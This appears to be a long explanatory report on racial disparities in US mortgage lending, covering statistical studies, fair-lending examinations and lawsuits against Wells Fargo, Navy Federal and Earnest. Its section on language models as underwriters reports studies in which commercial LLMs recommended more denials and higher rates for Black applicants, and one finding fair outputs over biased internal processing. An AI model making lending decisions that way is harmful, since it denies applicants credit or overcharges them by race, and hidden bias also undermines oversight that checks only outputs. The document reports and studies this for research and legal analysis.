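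Martinez reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants who looked similar on these variables. The ratio was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 1.4 for Latino applicants. In most debt categories, lenders approved white applicants earning under $100,000 at higher rates than Black applicants earning over $100,000.

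The "times as likely" figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate differences in denial rates. If lenders denied 10% of white applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 would mean they denied 16.7% of similar Black applicants, or 1.67 times as many. The distortion is small in this example but large elsewhere in the analysis. Martinez reports that applicants with debt-to-income ratios of 50% or more were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy ratios. That could be a ratio of denial rates only if lenders denied no more than about 2% of applicants with healthy ratios, because 46 times any higher rate would exceed 100%.

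Martinez also ran the regression separately for the largest lenders. Seven of them, including Navy Federal Credit Union and three lenders owned by homebuilders, appeared at least twice as likely to deny Black or Latino applicants as similar white ones. All seven said they follow the law. Fairway Independent Mortgage said its own analysis, which controls for credit, found no significant disparities.

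The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories. The objection is serious because the CFPB found that the median score was 35 points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants among those seeking conventional loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. Martinez could not control for the difference because the CFPB withholds scores from the public. In a reply published by RISMedia after the story appeared, the industry added that regulators say HMDA denial gaps alone can't be used to assess fair lending.

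The trade groups also complained that the analysis excluded FHA loans, which serve many borrowers with lower scores. This objection is weaker, because conventional lending can reasonably be studied separately and white applicants for FHA loans also got them more often, about 75% of the time compared with 65% for Black applicants.

More recent studies have used many more public records. National Mortgage Professional's *Racial Gaps In Mortgage Denials Persist Despite Industry Progress* describes a *Financial Times* analysis of 39.5 million applications from 2018 to 2023. After adjusting for income and other observable factors, the analysis found that Black applicants were 2.1 times as likely to be denied as white applicants. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) examines more than 30 million home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. It found that Black applicants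 were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than white applicants with similar recorded finances at the same lender, and that observable characteristics explained at most 41% of the gap.

These results show that The Markup's finding was not limited to 2019. They don't resolve the industry's objection, because more applications can't make up for missing credit scores.

Garcia and Garriga also found that denial rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points when the debt-to-income ratio reaches 50%. An analysis that controls for this ratio with a few broad categories can group together applicants with quite different chances of denial if one category includes ratios on both sides of 50%. The Markup's analysis did have a category boundary at 50%.

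### Separating the software's recommendation from the lender's decision

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) examined how often lenders engaged in disparate treatment, that is, treated applicants with the same risk differently because of race. They analyzed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate loans, including refinances and government-backed loans. They used the confidential HMDA data, which include credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems.

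Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. The software, which can't use race or neighborhood, did not recommend approval for 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white ones. A lender that followed the software exactly would therefore have had almost the same gap in denial rates as real lenders.

The table gives the gap between each group and white applicants, in percentage points, as the researchers added controls.

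| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's denials, no controls | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Controlling for the software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Adding credit score, debt, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender and other factors | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Software's unfavorable recommendations, no controls | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Software's unfavorable recommendations, same controls | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

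The software's recommendations explain only about half of the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants, because lenders often depart from them. Lenders disagreed with the software on 15% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. Staff may have a sound reason, such as a low appraisal or income they could not verify, or they may be biased. The gap fell to 2 percentage points once the researchers accounted for credit scores and other recorded risks, which lenders' own overlays often cover.

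Two percentage points is small compared with the original gap, but across the 676,171 Black applicants in the sample it comes to about 13,500 extra denials over two years.

Bhutta and colleagues argue that even this overstates disparate treatment. The software rated Black applicants somewhat riskier than white applicants with the same recorded characteristics, so it must have used information that HMDA data omit, such as cash reserves. If Black applicants have smaller reserves on average, a lender that requires large reserves from everyone will deny Black applicants more often.

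To test this, the researchers measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants also had larger unexplained gaps, with a correlation of 0.63 for Black applicants, and the least strict lenders had gaps close to zero. Among 48 lenders whose FHA and VA loans the researchers could follow, stricter ones had fewer borrowers fall 60 days behind within a year, even among loans with similar recorded risks. The extra strictness therefore seems to have screened out some real risk.

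This is good evidence that missing risk factors explain part of the 2-point gap for Black applicants. The evidence is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, whom the software did not rate as noticeably riskier than similar white applicants. Lenders often attributed their unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify.

The reasons lenders give for denials may be accurate and still reflect unequal treatment. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were more likely than similar white borrowers to report a delayed closing, and far more likely to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. If staff give some applicants less help, more of those applicants' files will be incomplete, and denying them will look justified.

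The researchers also checked whether gaps were larger where they would expect more discrimination. They found no clear sign of this in markets dominated by a few lenders. Gaps were somewhat larger in areas with more racist internet searches, but so were the gaps in the software's recommendations. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was about 4 points at online lenders, roughly double that at other lenders. The researchers take this as evidence against bias by staff, since applicants to online lenders have less contact with staff. It also suggests that automation alone doesn't remove the gap.

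An earlier study by Munnell and colleagues, using Boston applications from the early 1990s, found an unexplained gap of about 8 points. Bhutta and colleagues again report a gap of 1 to 2 points in the version they published in the *Journal of Finance* (2025), and they attribute most of the decline to better compliance with fair-lending law. They conclude that stronger enforcement could do little to narrow today's denial gap, but warn that overt discrimination might increase if enforcement relaxed. Their data come from years when federal examiners still tested for disparate impact, so the data can't show how lenders will behave under the 2026 rule.

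The study does not test for disparate impact. A credit score explains a denial in the regression even if it describes the applicant inaccurately, and thin credit files make scores less accurate for minority applicants. Bhutta and colleagues say that strict overlays may not be fully justified when the government carries most of the default risk. The 2 points therefore do not measure all the unfairness in mortgage lending.

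### Prices at online and traditional lenders

An applicant who gets a loan can still pay too much for it. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) studies this by comparing borrowers in the same cell of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's fee grid. Fannie and Freddie guarantee the loans they buy, so the lender pays the same charge for credit risk on every borrower in a cell. If one borrower pays a higher interest rate than another, the reason must be something other than credit risk, such as less shopping around or fewer competing lenders nearby.

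Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, on both these loans and FHA loans. The differences were largest in neighborhoods with many minority residents, and the estimated total cost was more than $450 million a year.

Online and traditional lenders had similar rate gaps for Black and Latino borrowers on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Online lenders' gaps were smaller on FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinances in 2018 and 2019. An online lender has no loan officer to judge a borrower in person, but its pricing software could still charge more to people who seem unlikely to compare offers. If those people are disproportionately Black or Latino, a gap can appear even if the software doesn't use race.

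The national total sounds large partly because the market is large. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so one extra basis point on $1 trillion of loans costs borrowers $100 million a year. Bhutta and colleagues estimated unexplained rate gaps of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers in 2018 and 2019. Those gaps add $1 to $2 to the monthly payment on a $200,000 loan. They also found unexplained gaps in upfront fees of $40 and $80 on a loan of that size.

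Economists disagree about how to interpret a racial gap in mortgage rates. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called "discount points", for a lower rate. Suppose a lender offers everyone a $200,000 loan at 7%, or at 6.75% for an extra $2,000. If white borrowers choose the second option more often, they will have lower rates on average even though the lender made everyone the same offer. Bhutta and Hizmo argued in an earlier study of FHA loans that such choices may explain the apparent gap. This is a good reason to compare rates and fees together. But differences in borrowers' choices don't fully clear the lender, because loan officers may explain the options better to some borrowers than to others.

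Another approach is to compare what the lender earns from each group of borrowers. Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel applied a test of this kind to about 80,000 personal loans from an online platform in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025). The test would be harder to apply to mortgages. Bhutta and colleagues note that researchers lack data on the profit from each mortgage, and that default rates are a poor substitute when the government guarantees so many loans.

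### What better prediction would do to approvals and prices

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied a change that most mortgage lenders had not yet made, from logistic regression to machine learning. They predicted default on US mortgages with both methods, then put the predictions into a simple model of a credit market to see who would get loans and at what price.

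*Predictably Unequal?*, by Goldsmith-Pinkham and other researchers, found that machine learning predicted default better, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from it. FinRegLab accurately summarizes the study as showing that, in a simulated market, approvals would probably rise for every group, while average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Bhutta and colleagues, also accurately, cite it as showing that better models might slightly reduce gaps in denials.

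This could happen in two ways. The algorithm might infer a borrower's race from a combination of other variables, which the researchers call triangulation. Or it might fit the true relationship between finances and default more closely, which they call flexibility. An invented example shows how flexibility alone can widen a gap. Each group has 150 borrowers, and the older model assumes that risk falls by the same amount with each step up in credit score.

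| Credit score | Older model's estimate | True risk | Borrowers in group A | Borrowers in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.7% | 12% | 30 | 70 |
| Middle | 5.7% | 3% | 70 | 30 |
| High | 0.7% | 2% | 50 | 50 |

A flexible model that learned the true risks would lower its estimate only for the middle band, which contains 47% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups' average estimated risks would widen from 1.3 to 2.4 points. The model would not use group membership, and its estimates would be more accurate than before.

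Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the effect in the mortgage data to flexibility. If that is right, removing proxies for race from a machine-learning model would not prevent most of the increase in price differences. The result comes from a simulation that relies on repayment records from people who had already obtained mortgages. It can't show what would happen if lenders also added new data, such as rent payments, or searched for a less discriminatory model.

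### Language models as underwriters

Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang tested how commercial large language models would underwrite loans. They gave the models real application data and varied the applicant's race and credit score. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reported that the models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions largely removed the gap in approvals.

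Because the researchers changed the race themselves, missing credit history cannot explain the difference, as it could in studies of real loans. But the result applies only to the models and instructions they tested. Newer experiments have had mixed results.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes a test in which five models set mortgage rates using prompts that stated each applicant's race. With a short prompt, three of the models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of Mistral) produced racial gaps of at least 13.1 basis points, the unadjusted gap Popick found in real loans. Adding details such as the debt-to-income ratio generally reduced the gaps, but four of the five models had larger gaps than Popick found in real loans after controlling for similar factors.

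The approval result is different for more recent models. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested models on 1,500 pairs of constructed applications that matched in credit score, income, loan amount and other risk factors but had names associated with Black or white people. The models' decisions were fair, but the study found racial bias in their internal processing that could affect decisions. A lender's model could therefore pass a test of its outputs and then make biased decisions after the lender changed the prompt or retrained it.

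*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on processing mortgage applications and found that non-English names affected whether the models perceived applicants as foreign. The models also made many other mistakes. The best commercial model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong answers and missed ones. When the researchers added a method for judging how confident a model should be, the best score rose to 83.6% and the bias decreased. Some of the researchers work for Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company.

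These experiments limit the finding of Bowen and colleagues but do not overturn it. Some newer models no longer favor white applicants in a simple approval test, but a lender can infer little from that about prices, foreign-sounding names or the effect of its own prompt. Leaving out the applicant's name and race is an obvious precaution when a model makes or recommends decisions. This is harder when the model reads bank statements and tax returns, because the name is on every document.

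### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured and what they could control for.

| Study | Loans and years | Credit scores included? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez | Conventional purchase loans, 2019 | No | Odds of denial 1.8 times as high for Black applicants |
| Garcia and Garriga | Purchase loans, 2018–2024 | No | Denial 7.8 points more likely for Black applicants |
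| Bhutta and colleagues | Purchase and refinance loans, 2018–2019 | Yes | Denial 2.0 points more likely for Black applicants |
| Bartlett and colleagues (2022) | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and FHA loans, 2009–2015 and 2018–2019 | Yes, for prices | Higher rates costing minority borrowers over $450 million a year |

The 7.8-point and 2-point estimates differ mainly because only Bhutta and colleagues could control for credit scores and the software's recommendations. The same explanation applies to Bartlett and colleagues' work on approvals, which, according to Bhutta and colleagues, found denial gaps of 7 to 10 points without using credit scores. The 2-point estimate is clearly the better measure of disparate treatment, but the raw gap better describes who gets a mortgage, because families refused a loan are no closer to owning a home when their credit scores explain the refusal.

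The choice of units can also confuse readers. If lenders deny 8% of white applicants and 10% of similar Black applicants, the gap is 2 percentage points. A newspaper could accurately report that the Black applicants were 25% more likely to be denied, which sounds much worse.

Approval gaps and price gaps can also move in opposite directions. If the hypothetical lender approved everyone and charged each band enough to cover its losses, its 30-point approval gap would disappear, but group B's average charge would be about twice group A's. Whether researchers found an improvement or a new disparity would depend on whether they measured approvals or prices. Fuster and colleagues' results fit this pattern of a narrower approval gap and a wider price gap.

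The market has also changed since most of these studies. Mortgage companies, which don't take deposits, made almost two-thirds of home-purchase loans in 2025, while banks made less than a third (Richardson, 2026, *2026 NCRC Mortgage Market Series Part 1*). No study yet covers decisions made after Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score or allowed lenders to choose VantageScore 4.0.

### Applicants and decisions the studies miss

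HMDA records begin with an application, so they omit people who never applied. Some of these people don't apply because they expect to be turned down, and others ask about a loan but give up after a discouraging conversation. In a 2019 federal survey that Bhutta and colleagues cite, Black and Hispanic respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to fear being denied credit.

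Bhutta and colleagues tried to measure discouragement by comparing the number of applications with the number of credit checks by mortgage lenders. Black borrowers were slightly more likely than white borrowers to apply after a credit check, and Hispanic borrowers slightly less likely. This is some evidence against widespread discouragement, but the test covered only people who already had a mortgage. It left out renters trying to buy a first home, who are probably easier to discourage.

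Some people also drop out after applying. In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) followed more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and used logistic regression to test how race was related to denials, incomplete files, withdrawals and offers that applicants turned down. The Markup and Bhutta and colleagues both left incomplete and withdrawn applications out of their main analyses, so those analyses would miss any applicants who dropped out because of worse service.

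Studies of mortgage denials do not show whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers compare lenders' decisions with recorded risk factors and assume that those factors measure risk well enough. Controlling for income and credit history also excludes from the estimate the effects of any earlier discrimination by employers or lenders.

A market average is also a poor guide to any one lender. At least 85 of the 100 largest lenders in Bhutta and colleagues' data had an unexplained gap above zero for each of the three minority groups they plotted, and at least ten had a gap of 4 points or more. Some of the large gaps may come from strict rules that the lender applies to everyone, and others from staff who treat people differently. Distinguishing between these causes would require the lender's complete files, including its overlays, the underwriters' notes and the documents applicants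 submitted.

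## How lenders are examined and sued

Outsiders can get a lender's complete files in three main ways. Federal examiners can ask for them even if no one has complained. Private plaintiffs can demand them once a lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. State officials can order some lenders to produce them during an investigation.

### The steps of an examination

The federal regulators share a manual, the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* of 2009. Examiners begin with scoping, in which they review the lender's products, markets, complaints and HMDA data, ask how much discretion the staff have, and choose a few areas to study closely. One such area might be denials of Black applicants for refinance loans at a single processing center in 2025.

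Examiners request application records, written policies and, if the lender uses a scoring model, the documents that support it. Before relying on the data, they check a sample against the loan files. If there are enough applications, the agency's economists run a regression with controls taken from the lender's underwriting policy, such as credit scores and cash reserves.

Examiners also compare individual files, especially those of marginal applicants, whom an underwriter could reasonably have approved or refused. They look for the refused Black applicants with the mildest problems, then for approved white applicants whose problems were at least as bad. Suppose the lender refused a Black applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 46% and approved a white applicant with a ratio of 48% and a similar credit history. The lender might explain that the white applicant had enough savings to cover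 a year of mortgage payments. The examiners would check whether the underwriter recorded that reason at the time, and whether the lender had refused Black applicants with similar savings.

Examiners present apparent violations to the lender's managers and consider their explanations before reaching a conclusion. Examiners can direct the lender to correct a weakness, and Black and colleagues note that failure to do so can lead to formal enforcement. ECOA requires a bank regulator to refer a lender to the Justice Department if the regulator has reason to believe the lender has a pattern or practice of illegally discouraging or denying applications. The department can then sue or return the matter to the regulator.

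### What federal examiners stopped looking for

Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to review pending investigations that relied on it, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *In Response to President Trump’s Executive Order, the OCC Removes Disparate Impact* (2025) explains. In July 2025, the OCC, which supervises national banks, announced in its bulletin *Fair Lending* (2025) that examiners would no longer request, review or follow up on anything related to disparate-impact risk, including a bank's own analysis of it. Examiners still assess fair-lending risk, search HMDA data for signs of disparate treatment, and act if they find it.

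Examiners could therefore still ask the hypothetical lender why its underwriters override the model's refusals more often in group A than in group B. They would not question the cut-off that produces the approval gap or ask for the lender's memo on why it rejected a less discriminatory alternative.

The National Law Review noted in 2025 that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve had not yet made similar changes. The FDIC then removed disparate impact from its examination manual that August. The CFPB's new Regulation B has had a broader effect since July 2026, because every federal agency that enforces ECOA applies it. An examiner who wanted to cite a bank for disparate impact would now have to rely on the Fair Housing Act.

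The CFPB's own retreat matters most for mortgages because the CFPB, unlike the OCC, can examine nonbank mortgage companies, which make most home-purchase loans. In an April 2025 memorandum, the CFPB's chief legal officer told staff to halve the number of examinations and not to pursue redlining or bias cases based solely on statistics. The agency would pursue racial discrimination only if it was intentional and had identified victims. That excludes most disparities caused by a model, because the people affected don't know they were affected until someone analyzes the data.

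### What examiners ask about AI

Examiners now ask more about AI. According to the Reuters report that Sexton summarizes, the OCC and the Federal Reserve ask banks to map where they use AI in higher-risk areas, including lending. They also ask whether a bank can shut a system down if it goes wrong, whether the system can access data it was not meant to use, and whether a vendor's subcontractors meet the bank's own standards. The regulators are relying on existing rules to ask these questions. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in April that regulators should assess whether those rules are adequate for the future.

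None of the reported questions concerns differences in approval rates, so a bank could answer all of them well while using a model with a large and avoidable disparity. The questions may still produce useful evidence. Peter Idziak, a lawyer whom Sexton quotes, expects examiners to request the customer-call transcripts that AI tools now create automatically, and to use AI to search them for illegal conduct. Those transcripts could show whether loan officers gave some applicants more help than others, something loan files seldom record.

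### Wells Fargo: a disparity without a proven cause

The litigation against Wells Fargo began in 2022. Eight Black and Latino plaintiffs alleged that the bank used "race-infected lending algorithms" to deny minority applicants, delay their applications and give them worse terms. They wanted to represent a class of at least 119,100 people. Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to certify the class in his *Order re Class Certification* (2025).

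The plaintiffs had called their target the "CORE/ECS underwriting system". Discovery showed that this was several separate things:

- CORE is software that guides staff through an application and displays information. It does not make lending decisions.
- The Risk Engine applies tens of thousands of rules. One of them, for example, sets a minimum credit score of 700 for certain large purchase loans. Its largest component has 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data fields, and sorts applications into classes of credit risk.
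- The Enhanced Credit Score, or ECS, is a pair of scorecards, one for government loans and one for conventional loans. Each fits on two or three sheets of paper, and a person could work out a score by hand.
- Human underwriters see some of the results and make the final decision.

The plaintiffs' expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, used a regression to compare approval rates and found a statistically significant gap that key underwriting factors did not explain. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, largely accepted the calculation. She testified that "you will almost always find an underwriting disparity, on average, for minorities" and that only a review of individual files could show whether the bank had wrongly denied anyone.

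Donato ruled against the plaintiffs because they had no evidence connecting the gap to CORE or ECS. Under *Inclusive Communities*, they had to show that the policy they challenged caused the disparity. Class actions also require a question that has the same answer for every class member. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of female employees because a statistical gap in pay and promotions, across thousands of stores where managers had discretion, could not explain why each woman was paid less or not promoted. Donato found the same problem with hundreds of thousands of loan decisions that involved up to 14,000 rules and an underwriter's judgment.

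The plaintiffs had also made their task harder. To show that class members were creditworthy, they limited most of the proposed damages classes to people whom Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software, or Wells Fargo's own score, had approved before the bank denied them. If the bank's own score had approved an applicant, the denial presumably came from a later step.

The plaintiffs' one promising lead was that Wells Fargo, by their account, had identified three variables in its score as possible proxies for race: serious past delinquencies, the average age of an applicant's accounts, and recent credit inquiries. Donato replied that the plaintiffs had to prove that these variables caused the disparity. Because the scorecards were simple, an expert with the right data could have recalculated every score without each variable in turn and measured the effect.

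The ruling did not decide whether Wells Fargo had discriminated. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Dennis Ellis, told National Mortgage News (*Judge nixes class action bid in Wells Fargo redlining case*) that it was procedural and left the regression findings standing. He is right about the findings, but the missing proof of cause would be just as damaging at a trial. Donato left the plaintiffs to pursue their claims individually, and Wells Fargo's request for judgment without a trial was still undecided. The bank had not disputed that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, though a lender sued today almost certainly would.

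### Navy Federal: a class claim that survived, for now

Navy Federal, the country's largest credit union, serves members of the military and their families. In December 2023, CNN reported that the credit union had approved more than 75% of white applicants for conventional home-purchase loans in 2022, but less than 50% of Black applicants. Those rates give an adverse impact ratio below 0.67. CNN used public HMDA data and said it could not control for credit scores, cash deposits or an applicant's history with the lender.

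Nine applicants, eight Black and one Latino, sued Navy Federal on behalf of minority borrowers. They alleged that it ran every application through one secret algorithm and that some of the information it collected could serve as a proxy for race. In May 2024, Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed their claims of intentional discrimination for lack of evidence of intent but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. She also removed the class claims before discovery because the applicants' circumstances varied so much.

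The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, partly reversed her in a 2–1 decision on February 9, 2026. Inside Class Actions' *Fourth Circuit Announces Legal Framework for Pre-Discovery Motions to Deny Class Certification* (2026) explains that a judge there may reject a class before discovery only if the complaint shows that the class cannot meet the requirements for certification. Lenders have a strong reason to seek an early denial, because it spares them expensive discovery and forces each plaintiff to sue alone.

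The court agreed that the plaintiffs could not seek damages as a class. They lived in five states, had applied for at least four products and got different outcomes, so deciding what each person was owed would require thousands of separate inquiries. But the court revived the class that sought an order to change Navy Federal's practices. Judge Toby Heytens, whose opinion Navy Federal Credit Union (2026) attached to a later filing, listed questions that might have one answer for everybody: whether Navy Federal uses the same algorithm for every loan, whether that algorithm or something else causes the disparity, and, if the algorithm does, whether a legitimate interest justifies it.

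Judge Julius Richardson dissented and would have rejected both classes. He reasoned that the plaintiffs relied on vague claims about the algorithm, identified no uniform practice, and cited disparities that differed between products and minority groups, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices* (2026). A coalition of business groups had similarly argued in a brief that the loans had different underwriting standards, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Oliver v. Navy Federal Credit Union*.

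The Wells Fargo case suggests that this objection may eventually succeed. Those plaintiffs also described a single system, but discovery revealed many rules, two scorecards and human underwriters. However, the Navy Federal plaintiffs could hardly have described an algorithm that the lender keeps secret, so the majority was right to let them find out whether one existed before deciding whether they could challenge it as a group.

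Navy Federal told the Supreme Court that it would seek review, arguing that the ruling conflicts with decisions of another appeals court and many district courts. The Chief Justice gave it until June 9, 2026, to file, according to the docket for *Navy Federal Credit Union, Applicant v. Laquita Oliver, et al* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). The Fourth Circuit did not certify a class. Unless the Supreme Court intervenes, that question goes back to the district court, where the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

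### What plaintiffs need, and what protects a lender

A regression of approvals on race and credit factors is therefore only a start. To prove that a model caused a disparity, plaintiffs need:

- the scorecard or code for every version the lender used, with its rules, cut-offs and dates;
- each applicant's data, estimated risk, final decision and race;
- the instructions and notes that show how far underwriters followed the model;
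- the lender's own tests, including any alternatives it rejected.

With these, an expert can trace the effect of one variable. Suppose that refitting a scorecard without recent credit inquiries would move 70 of every 1,000 Black applicants, and 20 of every 1,000 white applicants, into a better risk class. Suppose also that underwriters approve otherwise similar applicants 30 percentage points more often in the better class. Using the variable then reduces approvals by 21 per 1,000 Black applicants and 6 per 1,000 white applicants, which accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the approval gap. The Wells Fargo plaintiffs offered no such analysis. Even if plaintiffs do, the lender can still try to justify using the variable.

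Lenders worry that their own fair-lending tests will help regulators and plaintiffs build a case against them. ECOA protects some self-tests from disclosure if the lender corrects the problems it finds, but Regulation B limits this protection to tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as applicants, so a statistical analysis of existing loan files doesn't qualify. Lenders often have lawyers direct these analyses in the hope that attorney-client privilege will cover them, though a lender that uses favorable results in its defense may have to disclose unfavorable ones too.

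The most useful records for a lender are those its staff made before anyone complained. They include the evidence that each variable predicts default, the expected cost of each alternative the lender rejected, and the reason for every override. Regulation B requires lenders to keep application records for 25 months, but borrowers have five years to sue under ECOA. A lender that deletes its files after 25 months could have no records to explain its decision if the borrower sues later.

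### Massachusetts and Earnest

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Earnest had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college in its refinancing model. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms. Two graduates with the same income and credit history could get different scores because their colleges had different default rates.

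Campbell also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, trained models on its underwriters' past discretionary decisions, failed to test the models for disparate impact, and sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for denial. Earnest settled, so no court ruled on these claims.

Besides the payment, the settlement required Earnest to stop using the college default rate and to stop automatically refusing applicants based on immigration status. Earnest agreed to keep an inventory of its models, with their training data and test results, and to set up a team to oversee its algorithms. It must test the models for unfair disparities at least once a year, look for less discriminatory alternatives, and report to the attorney general. This resembles the Upstart monitorship, except that Earnest reports to a public official who can go back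 to court.

A mortgage lender could face a similar case. Student loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act, so Massachusetts had to rely on ECOA and its own consumer-protection law. The ECOA argument is now much weaker, but a state suing over a mortgage model could add a Fair Housing Act claim, and New Jersey could also use its own disparate-impact rule.

### Which route can find a hidden disparity

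An applicant whom the hypothetical lender refuses may get an accurate notice and have no reason to suspect discrimination. Someone has to compare many applications to find out how approval rates differ between groups and whether a better model would narrow the gap, because a single notice can't show either.

| Route | What can start it | Evidence available at the start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
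| Federal examination | The regulator's own schedule | Complete files, including race, credit scores and model documents | Examiners now look mainly for disparate treatment |
| Private suit | A refused applicant, often after a news report | Public HMDA data and the applicant's own papers | Plaintiffs must allege a cause before they can see the model |
| State investigation | A complaint or the state's own decision | Records the state can order the lender to produce | Powers, laws and staff vary, and national banks are partly out of reach |

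Supervision is the best of these at finding disparities that applicants can't see. Black and colleagues contrast it with employment law, where the federal agency relies almost entirely on workers' complaints. Workers can't complain if they don't know that an algorithm screened them out. Supervision misses companies that only sell credit scores, which are outside the fair-lending regime even though their formulas affect millions of applications. It also depends on the priorities of whoever runs the agencies, as the changes since 2025 have shown.

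States can replace only part of federal supervision. *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) began when New York's attorney general noticed racial disparities in HMDA data. The Supreme Court held that a state may sue a national bank to enforce the state's own fair-lending law but may not subpoena the bank's records without going to court. A state can therefore investigate a nonbank lender like Earnest much more easily than a national bank like Wells Fargo. Because federal examiners no longer check national banks for disparate impact and state examiners aren't allowed to, it can be challenged there only through lawsuits.

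### Does statistical enforcement penalize sound lending?

Lenders argue that enforcement based on statistics punishes them for differences they did not create. If Courchane is right that almost every lender has an average gap, regulators and plaintiffs can target nearly any lender. Large lenders are the easiest targets because even their small gaps are statistically significant. The gap may also reflect risk factors that the regression leaves out.

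The method can also make a lender look worse for reaching more people. Suppose two lenders each approve 90% of white applicants. The first attracts 100 Black applicants with strong finances and approves 90. The second advertises widely, attracts 1,000 Black applicants with more varied finances, and approves 600. The first lender's adverse impact ratio is 1 and the second's is 0.67, even though the second approved 510 more Black applicants. Navy Federal's lawyers describe it as the nation's leading lender to Black borrowers. If its outreach brings in riskier applicants, that may explain part of the gap that CNN found.

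A lender that fears a lawsuit could respond by advertising less, or by making loans that borrowers can't repay. Defending a case is expensive even for a lender that would win. The Wells Fargo litigation took more than three years just to reach a ruling on the class, and Richardson called class actions "high-stakes affairs". A lender may settle without a court deciding whether its model caused the disparity.

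Supporters of statistical enforcement reply that the law already guards against this. The Wells Fargo plaintiffs showed a significant gap, even after controlling for credit factors, and still could not proceed as a class. If a lender's policy did cause the gap, the lender can defend the policy by showing that it is necessary, and a sound cut-off should pass that test. In an examination, examiners use the regression mainly to choose which files to read.

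They can also point out that reading files, the alternative Courchane proposed, would miss this kind of disparity. It is a good way to find out whether an underwriter treated two similar people differently. But if a scorecard gives too much weight to credit inquiries, every refused applicant's file will contain a low score and a denial that looks reasonable. Only a comparison across many applicants, with and without the variable, would reveal the problem.

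The reply is convincing about liability but less so about the cost of defending a case, since proving a justification can take years. Regulators could reduce that cost by rerunning a lender's applications through its model before making an accusation. Examiners already have access to the necessary data, while private plaintiffs usually have to sue to get it.
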